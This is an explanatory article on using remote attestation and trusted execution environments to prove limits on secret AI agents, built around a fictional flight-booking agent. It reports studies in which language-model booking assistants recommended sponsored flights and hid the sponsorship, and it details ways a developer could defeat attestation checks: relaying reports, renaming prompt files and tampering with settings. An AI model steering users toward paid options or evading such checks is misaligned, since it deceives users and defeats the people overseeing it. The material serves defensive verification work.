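# Remote attestation of limits on third-party AI agents whose prompts, code and weights stay secret

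## Why limits on a hidden agent are hard to check

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works out the steps of a task and carries them out by calling other services, such as to search a database, send a message or make a payment. Many companies run such agents as online services. The builder of an agent writes the prompts (the standing instructions to the model) and the surrounding code, and sometimes also trains the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Competitors could copy all of this, so the builder usually keeps it secret. Users see a chat window and the results of the agent's work. A platform that lists the agent, or gives it access to accounts and payment cards, may see little more.

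Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check a signed report of the software that a protected part of a computer has loaded. It can show that an agent ran inside a published program with certain limits built in, while the agent itself stays secret.

Without such a procedure, outsiders have little evidence to judge an agent by. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found 23 fully closed agents, no published results of internal safety tests for 25, and documented tests by an outside party for only three. These figures cover only what companies publish. A company may test its agent thoroughly without disclosing it, and a user cannot tell that company from one that never tested.

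### A flight-booking agent with five limits

Take a fictional agent that books flights. A user types in a destination, dates and a passport number. The agent looks for flights, recommends one, pays for it and passes the traveller's details to the airline. Its developer rents a server from a cloud company and offers the agent through a travel platform, where the listing states five limits:

- L1: The agent contacts only the airline and payment services.
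- L2: It spends at most 500 euros a day per user.
- L3: It sends passport data only to the airline.
- L4: It asks the user for approval before any payment above 200 euros.
- L5: It does not favour airlines that pay it commission.

L1 to L4 concern events at the agent's boundary: a network connection, a payment, a message with a passport number in it, and a question to the user. L5 concerns a preference, which can be in the prompt, the weights or the order of search results without causing any single forbidden event.

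Even the limits that look simple need care. Read literally, L1 bars the agent from using a language model on another company's servers, because the agent would be contacting a service that is neither an airline nor a payment service. The developer must then run the model on the same server as the agent or add the model's address to the list. If the developer adds the address, L3 requires the agent to remove passport numbers from everything it sends to the model.

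### Who knows what, and who could misreport it

The developer, which builds and operates the agent, knows the prompts, the code and any commission agreements, and has the most to gain from a false statement about them. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes this incentive in online travel, where an agency earns commission on each booking, hotels and airlines pay different rates, and a conversational agent reduces a page of options to a sentence of advice. In Liu's simulation, sales messages from a model that knew about the commission raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points over a plain factual description of the same offer. The travellers were themselves language models, and Liu picked cases close to the point of decision, so the result is weak evidence of the size of the effect on a live site.

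*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the situation that L5 forbids. Twenty-three language models acted as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that suggested, but did not order, prioritising the airlines that paid commission. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time; the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In a related test, GPT-5.1 failed to mention the sponsorship in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but a suggestion in a prompt that no user can read was enough to produce these results. The average rate of sponsored recommendations also rose from 48.6% for customers who seemed poor to 64.1% for those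 who seemed well off, so a tester who always poses as the same kind of customer would get the overall rate wrong.

Users can partly protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table first. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with this request, and the average share of sponsored recommendations across ten open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. However, the table can only contain flights that reached the model, so a developer could get past this defence by filtering out the cheap ones earlier. A user with a fair-looking table still has no evidence that L5 was in force.

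The host owns or controls the machine and knows which software it started there. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that a cloud company controls the hypervisor, the layer of software that runs its customers' virtual machines, and can use it to read a model's weights and a user's conversation unencrypted. A compromised operator can also alter the results of tool calls on their way to the agent. A host could report that it is running the current version of the flight agent when it has started an older one with a weaker check on spending. If the developer owns the machine, developer and host are the same party, and nobody independent vouches for which software is running.

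Most developers rent their language model from a model provider, and only the provider knows what produced each answer. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a provider can save money by answering a fraction of the requests with a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three unofficial resellers of well-known models for this kind of substitution. Of 24 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests), 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprint tests are probabilistic and do not show intent, and the result does not carry over to official providers. Still, the flight agent's developer could unknowingly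 name the wrong model.

Tool providers run the services that an agent calls, such as a flight search, and they know how they rank results and who pays them. A biased flight search could tilt the agent's recommendation without the developer knowing. Many agents reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tool calls. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP endpoints and found evidence of advertising on only 579, or 0.57%. This is a lower bound because the study could not reach services behind a login. Of the advertisements it found, 9.3% carried an explicit label, and 64.9% of their links hid the destination, so an agent that encounters an advertisement will often have no sign that the result is paid.

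The platform sees complaints and the traffic that passes through its own systems. It may earn money from each listing, and it could overstate how carefully it checked an agent before admitting it. Users know what they asked for and approved, but a user might deny having approved a ticket for 320 euros. Evidence that L4 was in force therefore also protects the developer.

No single party has full information about an agent. Staufer and colleagues give the example of Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot that businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the tool, and the businesses cannot inspect the underlying model.

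### Word, contract, published code, audit

A developer can easily promise that an agent obeys a limit without disclosing anything about the agent, but even an honest developer can be mistaken. Liu notes that travel companies write internal rules for their agents, such as not mentioning high-commission offers first. Outsiders cannot audit these rules, nobody ties them to the version in service, and they stop working without warning when the model's behaviour drifts.

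A contract can penalize the developer for breaking its promise, but the agent stays secret, so the user depends on somebody noticing the breach and on a court. A breach of L2 is easy to notice because the overspend appears on the card statement, while a breach of L5 is very hard to notice because any single recommendation of a more expensive flight has an innocent explanation, such as a better departure time or a shorter stopover. Public law has a similar gap. Liu reviews the European Union's Digital Services Act, the American rules on endorsements and several other texts, and finds that they prohibit manipulation or deception without prescribing a way to measure it.

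If a developer publishes an agent's code, anyone can look for the line that enforces L2. But publishing the code also reveals what the developer wanted to protect, and users still can't tell whether the server runs that code or an altered copy. For seven of the 30 agents in the index, the developer has published part of the system, the framework around the model. That could help with checking L1 or L2, but it would help little with L5 as long as the prompts and weights stay hidden.

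An auditor can inspect the secrets on everyone else's behalf, so that only one outsider sees them. Users then rely on the auditor's competence and independence. A common example is the SOC 2 report, which assesses a company's internal controls over security, availability and privacy. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recounts allegations that Delve, a start-up selling help with such reports, produced fraudulent ones for hundreds of customers. Corporate Compliance Insights reports a claim that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. Delve has disputed aspects of the allegations, which come from anonymous former customers and a leaked spreadsheet. Even an honest audit describes the agent only as it was during the audit, and the developer can change a prompt afterwards. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) objects that there is no auditor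 whom everybody trusts for agents that work across many platforms.

### The terms behind attestation

Neither published code nor an audit shows whether the server runs the software that somebody examined. Attestation addresses this gap using ideas from cryptography and computer security.

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from data of any length. The widely used SHA-256 always returns 256 bits, whether the input is a word or an operating system. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Anyone who holds the hash of an approved program can therefore recognise an exact copy, but cannot learn from the hash what the program does. A hash may not keep a short or predictable input secret, such as a passport number, because an attacker can hash every possible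 value and see which one matches.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data and that nobody has changed it since. Only the signer's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. Another party signs a certificate that ties the public key to its owner, and a chain of such certificates leads back to a root that the checker already accepts, such as the chip maker Intel or the cloud company Amazon Web Services. A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true. If the developer signs the sentence "L5 is in force", the developer cannot later deny having made the claim, but the user still has to trust that it is true.

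A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It protects the program inside it from the machine owner's system, including the operating system and the hypervisor. A TEE that holds a single program or a small image is called an enclave, and one that holds a whole virtual machine with its own operating system is called a confidential virtual machine. A TEE does not protect services outside it, and Forough and colleagues stress that an agent's storage, tools and remote model may all be outside even when its core runs inside.

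When software is loaded into a TEE, the hardware or firmware records a hash of it, called a measurement. The measurement identifies the code present at loading time, and data that the program takes in later does not change it. A developer can therefore keep an agent secret by having a published program measured first and then loading the agent into it, as Jin and colleagues do. The published program, or wrapper, stands between the agent and the outside world. The measurement identifies this wrapper and contains no information about the agent.

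The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would make the guarantee false. "Trusted" means that users have to rely on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. Engineers try to keep the base small so that people can examine it thoroughly. What it includes depends on the limit. For L2, it includes the code that adds up the day's payments and the storage that holds the running total. If the host can reset that total during the day, the host is also part of the base. For L5, the base may have to include the prompt and the model, which are kept secret from outsiders.

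With these terms the five ways compare as follows.

| Way | What the developer discloses | Whom or what the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's word | The claim | The developer and all its suppliers |
| Contract | The claim and the agreed penalty | Somebody to detect a breach, and a court to act on it |
| Published code | The code; for L5 also prompts and weights | Developer and host to run that code, and reviewers to have read it properly |
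| Trusted auditor | Everything, to one outsider | The auditor, and the developer not to change the agent afterwards |
| Attestation | The wrapper and its measurement | The maker of the TEE, in some designs the cloud company, and whoever reviewed the wrapper |

A developer can combine an audit, attestation and a contract. An auditor might examine the wrapper once, attestation would show that the running copy matches the one the auditor examined, and a contract could provide compensation if L5 still fails.

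### Three questions about any proof

A user or platform that receives a proof about the flight agent has to ask whether a specific program ran, whether that program enforces the limit, and whether the limit protects the user. Each question needs different evidence, and confirming one does not confirm the next.

L4 requires approval above 200 euros. Hardware and signatures can establish that a particular wrapper was running when the agent made a booking, but checking whether that wrapper enforces L4 requires reading and testing its code. For example, a wrapper might compare the number on the invoice with 200 and ignore the currency. It would then let a ticket for 190 pounds through without approval, although the ticket costs more than 200 euros, and the proof that the wrapper ran would still be valid.

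Even if a reviewer finds and removes that mistake, the agent can still book the outward and return flights as two tickets at 150 euros each. Neither payment crosses the threshold, so the wrapper doesn't request approval, and the user spends 300 euros without approving anything even though L4 is in force. Similarly, the agent can comply with L5 by earning no commission itself and still book a more expensive flight, because the flight search it uses puts airlines that pay the search company at the top.

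## How a remote machine proves which software it is running

Suppose the travel platform has reviewed a wrapper that enforces L1 to L4. It can use remote attestation to check whether the server behind the flight agent is running that wrapper.

WhatsApp already uses such a procedure. Its owner, Meta, built a system called Private Processing, in which a language model summarises users' messages on Meta's servers without Meta being able to read them (Meta, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, 2025). Meta is both developer and host, and it keeps the prompts and the model's weights private, like the flight agent's developer. The user's phone is the verifier. The security firm Trail of Bits audited an early version for Meta. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 problems. The auditors rated eight of these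 as high severity, and all eight concern the attestation in some way. Meta fully fixed six of them and partly fixed the other two. The auditors had the complete source code and access to running machines, which an outside researcher would not have.

### One attestation, step by step

When a phone connects to Private Processing, the following happens:

1. The phone generates a random number, or nonce, and sends it with the request to connect.
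2. The hardware has already measured the software. When the confidential virtual machine started, a security processor inside the AMD chip hashed the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the kernel's start-up options.
3. A program in the virtual machine generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key in protected memory. It gives the security processor a hash of the public key, and a hash of a bundle of data that includes the nonce.
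4. The security processor writes a report. It contains the measurement, the version of the chip's firmware, some security settings and, in a data field that the software can fill, the two hashes. The processor signs the report with a key that belongs to this one chip.
5. The phone checks the report. The certificates have to lead from the chip's key to AMD's root key, which is built into the app. The firmware must be recent enough, the nonce must be the one the phone has just sent, and the public key of the connection must match the hash in the report. Finally, the measurement must belong to software that Meta has registered in an external log.

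If a check fails, the phone closes the connection and sends no messages. The travel platform could check the flight agent's server in the same way. Intel's equivalent technology, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), produces a similar report. A separate Intel enclave signs that report, and the certificates lead to Intel, according to *SoK*, a survey of attestation in public clouds (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025).

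The firmware version is easy to check incorrectly. The firmware itself fills in the version number in the report, so an attacker who has taken over an old, vulnerable version can enter the newest number. AMD's certificate for the signing key also contains the version, and the attacker cannot change the certificate or sign with the key of a newer version. Hess and colleagues found that the WhatsApp app checked only the number in the report. Meta now compares that number with the one in the certificate.

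### How one hash covers the whole start-up

A computer starts in stages. The firmware loads the kernel, and the kernel loads programs such as the wrapper. To cover all of them with one short value, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a register, a small protected storage cell. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend the register by a fixed rule:

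new = Hash(old, Hash(component))

Here "old" is the register's content before the update, "component" is the file about to start, and "new" is the register's content afterwards. The inner hash reduces the file to a fixed length, and the outer hash combines the result with everything that came before.

Suppose the developer changes one line of the wrapper to raise the daily limit in L2 from 500 to 5,000 euros. The table uses made-up four-character hashes, whereas a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.

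| Component | Its hash | Register, approved wrapper | Register, changed wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0000 | 0000 |
| Firmware | 3fa1 | Hash(0000, 3fa1) = 81c4 | Hash(0000, 3fa1) = 81c4 |
| Kernel | b207 | Hash(81c4, b207) = 5e90 | Hash(81c4, b207) = 5e90 |
| Wrapper | 6d2e if approved, 19f8 if changed | Hash(5e90, 6d2e) = a73b | Hash(5e90, 19f8) = 04dc |
| Settings file | 44b0 | Hash(a73b, 44b0) = c915 | Hash(04dc, 44b0) = 7e62 |

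The settings file is the same in both cases, but the final values differ because each register value depends on the one before it. The platform accepts only c915, so it rejects 7e62. The changed wrapper cannot hide the change, because the kernel recorded the wrapper's hash before starting it. Once running, the wrapper could extend the register again, but it has no practical way to find an input that brings the value back to c915.

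The final value does not show which component changed, so the machine can send a list of the component hashes with the report. The verifier then repeats the calculation to check whether the list produces the signed value.

Intel TDX applies this rule in four registers, which according to Eisoldt and colleagues typically cover firmware data, operating system code, start-up options and events after the start. Another register holds the measurement of the initial firmware. AMD's report contains a single measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory, and in the basic case this covers only the virtual firmware. Meta extends the coverage by placing hashes inside measured files. AMD's measurement then covers a small start-up file system, which contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it. Anyone who changes the main file system must also change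 the expected hash, which changes the measurement.

### Why the report contains a nonce and a key

Without a nonce or a key, a report would remain usable indefinitely. The flight agent's developer could run the approved wrapper for one day, save the report, switch to an unrestricted agent and keep presenting the old report. A nonce prevents this because the old report does not contain the number the platform has just chosen.

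However, a nonce does not prevent a relay. Suppose the developer runs the approved wrapper on one server, which has no users, and an unrestricted agent on another. The platform connects to the unrestricted agent and sends a nonce. The agent's server forwards the nonce to the idle server, obtains a genuine report and returns it to the platform. The signature, version, nonce and measurement are all correct, but the platform is exchanging data with a machine that enforces none of the limits and receives the user's passport number in readable form.

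To prevent a relay, the wrapper must generate a key pair inside the TEE, keep the private key there and supply the hash of the public key for the report's data field. The platform then encrypts its connection with this public key. A server in the middle can still forward the report, but without the private key it can only pass encrypted data on to the wrapper. If it substitutes its own public key, that key won't match the hash in the report. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for an encrypted service that runs language models for customers, describes the same method as protection against a host that impersonates the protected machine. The method only works if the wrapper never gives out the private key, so a reviewer has to confirm this in the wrapper's code.

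The early version of Private Processing included the key in the report but not a nonce. Hess and colleagues describe how engineers at Meta could have exploited this by buying an ordinary AMD server processor, starting the genuine WhatsApp software on it and tampering with the memory to extract the private key. An ordinary computer placed between the users and the real servers could then have used the stolen key and its report for any number of later connections. Attacks on memory are often unreliable and conspicuous, but without a nonce, one success in a private laboratory would have been enough. Meta now includes the phone's nonce in every report, so a thief would need a new report for each connection.

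A nonce does not help if the chip's signing key has leaked, because whoever holds that key can sign new reports. Keys from compromised AMD processors are freely available online, and the WhatsApp app accepted reports from any genuine AMD chip. Meta has since started publishing a list of the chips it uses, which Hess and colleagues consider a partial fix.

### Who sends the evidence to whom

A phone that checks a server directly is the simplest arrangement. Often a separate service does the checking and several parties rely on its result. The usual vocabulary for this comes from RFC 9334, which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops internet standards, under the title *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. It defines three main roles:

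- The attester produces evidence about itself. For the flight agent, this is the protected machine with the wrapper.
- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and a policy, and issues an attestation result.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether the agent may charge a user's card. This could be the travel platform, the airline or the payment service.

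The verifier relies on two further roles. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements to expect. One organisation can take on several roles. When an agent's contents are secret, it matters who provides the reference values. If the platform has only the developer's statement that the measurement c915 belongs to the approved wrapper, it still has to trust the developer.

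The IETF describes two patterns for passing evidence and results between the parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the result, much as an employer contacts an applicant's former employers. In the passport model, the attester first sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can keep and present to several relying parties.

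Cohere uses both. On machines with AMD processors, the customer's program sends a nonce and checks the evidence itself, so the customer is both verifier and relying party. For the graphics processor, the program consults a service run by the manufacturer, NVIDIA. On machines with Intel processors, the Intel Trust Authority service checks the evidence and issues a signed token, which the customer's program checks.

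The passport model would suit the flight agent if the platform, the airline and the payment service all wanted proof, because the agent could show them all the same result. But the result describes the machine at the time of issue, so Cohere makes its tokens valid for only a few minutes. With a background check, each relying party can request fresh evidence, but it may also see that evidence, which can contain sensitive information. A developer who does not want the platform to notice each change of model or prompt may therefore prefer a passport.

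In both models, the relying party must trust the verifier. The IETF suggests that a cautious relying party could ask the verifier to attest its own software first. According to Cohere, Intel offers this for its Trust Authority, whose components run in Intel enclaves. Such a check could reveal a dishonest operator of the service, but it does not help a customer who doubts Intel's hardware, because the proof relies on the same hardware.

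### What a cloud customer can check

An attestation can be genuine and still not cover the program that enforces the limits. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, distinguish four attestation levels for confidential virtual machines:

| Level | What the evidence covers | What the platform learns about the flight agent |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The processor and its security hardware | The agent's machine has a genuine chip in a known configuration |
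| AL2 | The firmware that protects memory and starts the virtual machine | The protection runs on known firmware |
| AL3 | The kernel of the operating system inside the virtual machine | The wrapper runs on a known kernel |
| AL4 | All other software, including services and applications | The machine has loaded the approved wrapper |

The wrapper belongs to AL4, so evidence for L1 to L4 has to reach that level. Thijsman and colleagues write that basic attestation mainly covers AL1 and AL2, and only their state at launch. From such a report, the platform would know that the developer rents a real confidential virtual machine with known firmware, but not which wrapper, if any, the developer runs in it.

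Cloud companies offer a virtual Trusted Platform Module (vTPM) to cover the higher levels. It imitates in software a security chip found in many computers, and its registers store measurements of the kernel and the programs. But a cloud company that controls the vTPM could falsify its registers. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) considers the services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon and objects that the customer has to trust the cloud company in each case, although confidential computing is meant to make such trust unnecessary. Eisoldt and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that all the major cloud companies kept control over critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervened in the attestation procedure itself. These services may have changed since.

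A vTPM can also run inside the confidential virtual machine, at a privilege level that the rest of the machine cannot reach. AMD's hardware provides four privilege levels. The host then cannot access the vTPM's registers, and the customer can rely on them as long as AMD's measurement covers the vTPM's code. The customer still needs to know what that code does. Thijsman and colleagues note that cloud customers often have little or no visibility into the software that runs in the virtual machine, and they recommend firmware with open formats and preferably open source code.

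A customer can usually check the chip's signature and the firmware version. To check the kernel and the wrapper, the customer needs either a start-up chain like Meta's, in which each measured file contains the hash of the next, or a vTPM that the cloud company may control. The travel platform should ask the flight agent's developer which of these it uses, because with the vTPM the cloud company is part of the trusted computing base for every limit.

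### From a hash back to the source code

The platform can use a validly signed value such as c915 only if somebody has established which software produces it. A reviewer who has read the wrapper's source code cannot get this value by hashing the source, because the server runs a compiled version. Compiler output can depend on the compiler's version, the date and the order of the files, so two people who compile the same code may get different hashes. A reviewer then cannot tell whether an unfamiliar hash comes from a harmless difference or a backdoor.

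A reproducible build avoids this problem. The developer publishes the source code with exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets an identical file and therefore the same measurement. Cohere states that the software in its protected machines is open source and reproducible, so that customers can rebuild it and compare. If a developer cannot make the build reproducible, an automated build service can sign a record of which source code version the file came from. The platform must then trust the build service and everyone who can change its configuration.

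At the time of the audit, Private Processing lacked reproducible builds, and Meta's engineers compiled one part of the start-up firmware by hand. Hess and colleagues describe how a single engineer could have used this to plant a backdoor. The firmware compares the 32-byte hashes of the start-up files with the expected ones. In this scenario, the engineer replaces it with a version that compares only the first four bytes. Finding a malicious file that matches in four bytes takes about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage, while matching all 32 would take about 2^256. The altered firmware behaves normally in tests, and Meta approves its measurement together with a legitimate update. The engineer can then start a malicious system that produces valid reports.

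Meta has since automated its builds and records where each file came from. This makes it harder for one engineer to act alone, but it mainly assures Meta itself. When the audit ended, outsiders still could not rebuild the complete software, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes full reproducibility as an unsolved problem.

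Because the phone cannot judge whether the software is harmless, Meta registers the hash of every release in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare, and the phone accepts only registered software. Meta could still register a harmful version, but researchers could notice the entry and examine the program. Hess and colleagues found that the phone originally did not check which log an entry came from, so an engineer could have registered malicious software in a test log that nobody monitored. They also found that entries never expired, so the phone would have kept accepting old versions with known flaws. Meta fixed both mistakes, and entries for the virtual machine's software now expire after three weeks.

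The log also covers material that Meta keeps secret. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), on a second audit of the same service, mentions that the log contains hashes of the prompts. Contracted reviewers can read the prompts under a confidentiality agreement, and the hash links the prompt they read to the one in use. A developer could have the flight agent's prompt checked for L5 this way without publishing it.

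But the hash has to cover everything that affects which prompt the agent uses. Meta hashed the contents of a folder of private files in the order of the file names, but did not hash the names. Suppose the flight agent's folder contains a file "a-old", with a discarded prompt that favours certain airlines, and a file "b-prompt", with the neutral prompt that the wrapper loads. After the review, the developer renames "b-prompt" to "c-unused" and "a-old" to "b-prompt". The contents are still in the same order, so the hash is the same, but the wrapper now loads the biased prompt. Hess and colleagues rated this problem low severity, and Meta did not fix it, mainly because its private files cannot contain code that runs. That is a reasonable answer for a system that has to keep messages confidential, but a different prompt is enough to break L5.

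### Settings that the measurement leaves out

A program's behaviour also depends on its settings, which the host may supply after the hardware takes the measurement. In Private Processing, the host gave the virtual machine a disk image with configuration files that the measurement did not cover. One of these files set environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load extra code. Hess and colleagues explain that an engineer with access to the host could have used it to replace the main service with a copy that leaks messages. The phone would still have received a valid report with the expected measurement.

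The hardware description was another gap. A virtual machine learns which devices it has from ACPI tables, which can contain small programs that the operating system runs while it starts. The hypervisor, which the host controls, supplies these tables. Hess and colleagues wrote a table for a device that does not exist and used it to change a value in the virtual machine's memory. Because the tables were not part of the measurement, the attack would not have changed the report.

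Meta fixed the ACPI table problem by including the table's expected hash in the measurement. The virtual machine now compares the table with this hash when it starts. To fix the environment variable problem, Meta allows only a fixed set of names and limits each value to 50 characters, which may only be letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

A filter of this kind can keep out foreign code, but it cannot protect a limit. If the wrapper reads the daily spending limit from a file that the host supplies, 50000 passes the filter as easily as 500, and the measurement is the same for both. To protect the limit, the developer has to write it into the wrapper, include the settings file in the chain of hashes, or have the wrapper put a hash of the settings into the report's data field. The same applies to the list of permitted addresses in L1 and the threshold in L4. If the wrapper accepts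 new settings while running, a measurement taken at the start does not cover them.

Trail of Bits recommends testing such systems with deliberately wrong inputs, which would have revealed many of the problems in Private Processing. A reviewer of the flight agent could change each limit in turn, request a new report and see whether the platform rejects it. If the platform accepts a report from a machine with a spending limit of 50,000 euros, the report is not evidence that L2 was in force.

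## What the hardware must be trusted for

Even if a reviewer has read the flight agent's wrapper and the measurement covers every limit, the platform's evidence is still a report signed by a machine that may belong to the developer, who gains most from a false report.

### When the developer owns the machine

Confidential computing is the industry's name for using TEEs to protect data while a program works on it. The typical customer puts secrets on a rented machine and does not want the company that runs the machine to read them. In 2021, Amazon Web Services (AWS) described protection from the cloud operator as its customers' key concern. Forough and colleagues also build their survey around adversaries who control the infrastructure.

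Such a customer has no reason to attack its own machine, but the flight agent's developer might. The developer gains nothing by stealing the prompts and weights, which it already knows, but a false report would let it drop the spending limit or pass passport numbers to an advertiser. If it also owns the server, it controls the hypervisor, can open the case and has as much time as it likes.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the same problem for international AI treaties, where the inspected party holds the chips. Unlike a travel start-up, a state may also have influence over the manufacturer, but the start-up has the same access to the hardware in its own server room.

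This changes which leaks matter. If the host and developer are the same company, the host can read the prompt inside the TEE without any secret being revealed. If the host can read passport numbers, L3 has failed, because the numbers have reached someone other than the airline. If the host can extract the key the chip uses to sign its reports, the developer can use it to claim to be enforcing any limit.

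### What the report cannot show

A verifier has to take four things on trust:

- The manufacturer has kept its signing keys safe. Gloria Z points out that somebody who can certify new keys is as dangerous as somebody who has stolen a chip's key.
- The chip and its firmware isolate the protected memory and record measurements correctly. Outsiders can see little of how manufacturers design and make their chips.
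- The cloud company's isolation layer works, if that layer protects the software and produces the report.
- Nobody with physical access has tampered with the machine. A report contains nothing about locks, guards or who has opened the case.

Each of these matters more for some products than for others. The table compares AWS Nitro Enclaves, which AWS offers on its own hardware, with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The AMD reports in WhatsApp's service come from SEV-SNP.

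| | AWS Nitro Enclaves | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What isolates the software | AWS's hypervisor and hardware | Intel's processor and firmware | AMD's processor and firmware |
| Who vouches for the report | AWS | Intel | AMD |
| Who has the machine | Normally AWS | Whoever owns the server | Whoever owns the server |
| Position on physical attacks | AWS claims protection through a security chip | Intel declares them out of scope | AMD declares them out of scope |

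AWS names its own hypervisor as the root of trust for Nitro Enclaves, and its own certificates back the attestation signature. Eisoldt and colleagues therefore left Nitro Enclaves out of their comparison of cloud services. The attestation gives no added assurance to a customer who distrusts Amazon as a cloud provider, because Amazon is also the manufacturer vouching for the enclave.

This objection is much weaker for the flight agent, since the travel platform is worried about the developer and AWS is a separate company. The platform may even prefer a signature from AWS, because the developer cannot produce one on an ordinary server in its office. But according to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, customers can also have Nitro-based hardware, called Outposts, in their own buildings. A platform that relies on AWS's guards should not accept an agent that runs on Outposts.

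The developer can still reach the enclave through its parent instance, the ordinary virtual machine it belongs to. The AWS customer runs the parent, and for the flight agent that customer is the developer. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) describes the parent as the only component with direct access to the enclave and as the place an attack would come from. The wrapper therefore has to treat all input from the parent as possibly hostile.

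AWS (2026) claims that no person or system, including its own staff, has any way to log in to the host machines or read a customer's memory. It cites the hardware design, the absence of a login interface and its service terms. The service terms are the only one of these that an outsider can read without AWS's help.

Intel and AMD vouch for machines that other companies operate, but the cloud company must still be trusted because it supplies part of the trusted software. In four of the five services that Eisoldt and colleagues examined, the start-up software was closed source. Amazon, which ran the fifth, had published its firmware, but that service's attestation report did not cover the operating system.

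AMD has two kinds of signing key: one belongs to an individual chip, and the other belongs to a cloud company, so that the company can move virtual machines between its servers. A report signed with a company's key contains an identifier for that company. Eisoldt and colleagues found company keys at Amazon and chip keys at Microsoft and Google. A report signed with Amazon's key gives the platform some evidence that the agent runs at Amazon and not in the developer's office.

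### Attacks in 2025 and 2026, and the manufacturers' replies

Researchers repeatedly defeated Intel's and AMD's protections in these two years. A platform should look first at what access the attacks required, because that determines who could repeat them.

Some attacks required only administrator rights on the host. In February 2025, AMD announced that a flaw found by Google researchers could compromise a virtual machine's confidentiality and integrity, and rated its severity as high. In April 2026, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* described a flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich had reported. AMD gave it a medium severity score and mentioned only a possible loss of integrity, but Tom's Hardware reported that a malicious host could read the protected memory and forge attestation reports. Two other AMD bulletins from 2026, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* and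 *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, also concern a malicious hypervisor. AMD released updates for all four flaws.

A host can also learn secrets without breaking into the TEE, by observing how the protected program uses the hardware that the two share. Such leaks are called side channels, and researchers have shown them on both technologies. AMD's bulletins on this work, *SNPeek* and *TDXRay*, classify them as known behaviour outside the scope of its protection, although its newest processors contain some features against them. AMD advises software developers to write programs whose running time does not depend on secret data. This is sensible advice for a customer who wants to keep secrets from the host, but for the flight agent it leaves the protection of passport numbers to the developer, who may be the one trying to read them. The platform's reviewer therefore has to check the wrapper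 for side channels too.

Other attacks required physical access to the server. Intel confirmed that two teams had found ways to attack protected data on its processors, including the keys that sign attestations. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), one of the teams extended its work to newer server processors, up to the Xeon 6 family. The team also compromised encrypted data on AMD machines. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers behind one of the earlier attacks confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix it.

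Both manufacturers replied that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD announced no countermeasures in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for the first two attacks, so a platform that only follows the catalogue could miss them. Intel also pointed to an optional protection mode on newer processors that helps against one of the two. AMD has since supplied updates for another attack that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), although it considers the attack outside its threat model.

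An attack is "out of scope" if the manufacturer never promised protection against it, whether the attack is easy or difficult. The exclusion is reasonable for a customer whose data sits in a guarded building, but it is a serious gap when the server's owner is the party whose honesty the platform wants to check.

### What a platform can demand

A platform can guard against flaws that the manufacturer has fixed by requiring a minimum firmware version. AMD expresses the version in the report as a number. For EPYC 9004 servers, the February 2025 fix corresponded to 23 (0x17 in AMD's hexadecimal notation), and the April 2026 bulletin requires at least 28 (0x1C). A platform that left its minimum at 23 would still accept servers without the later update.

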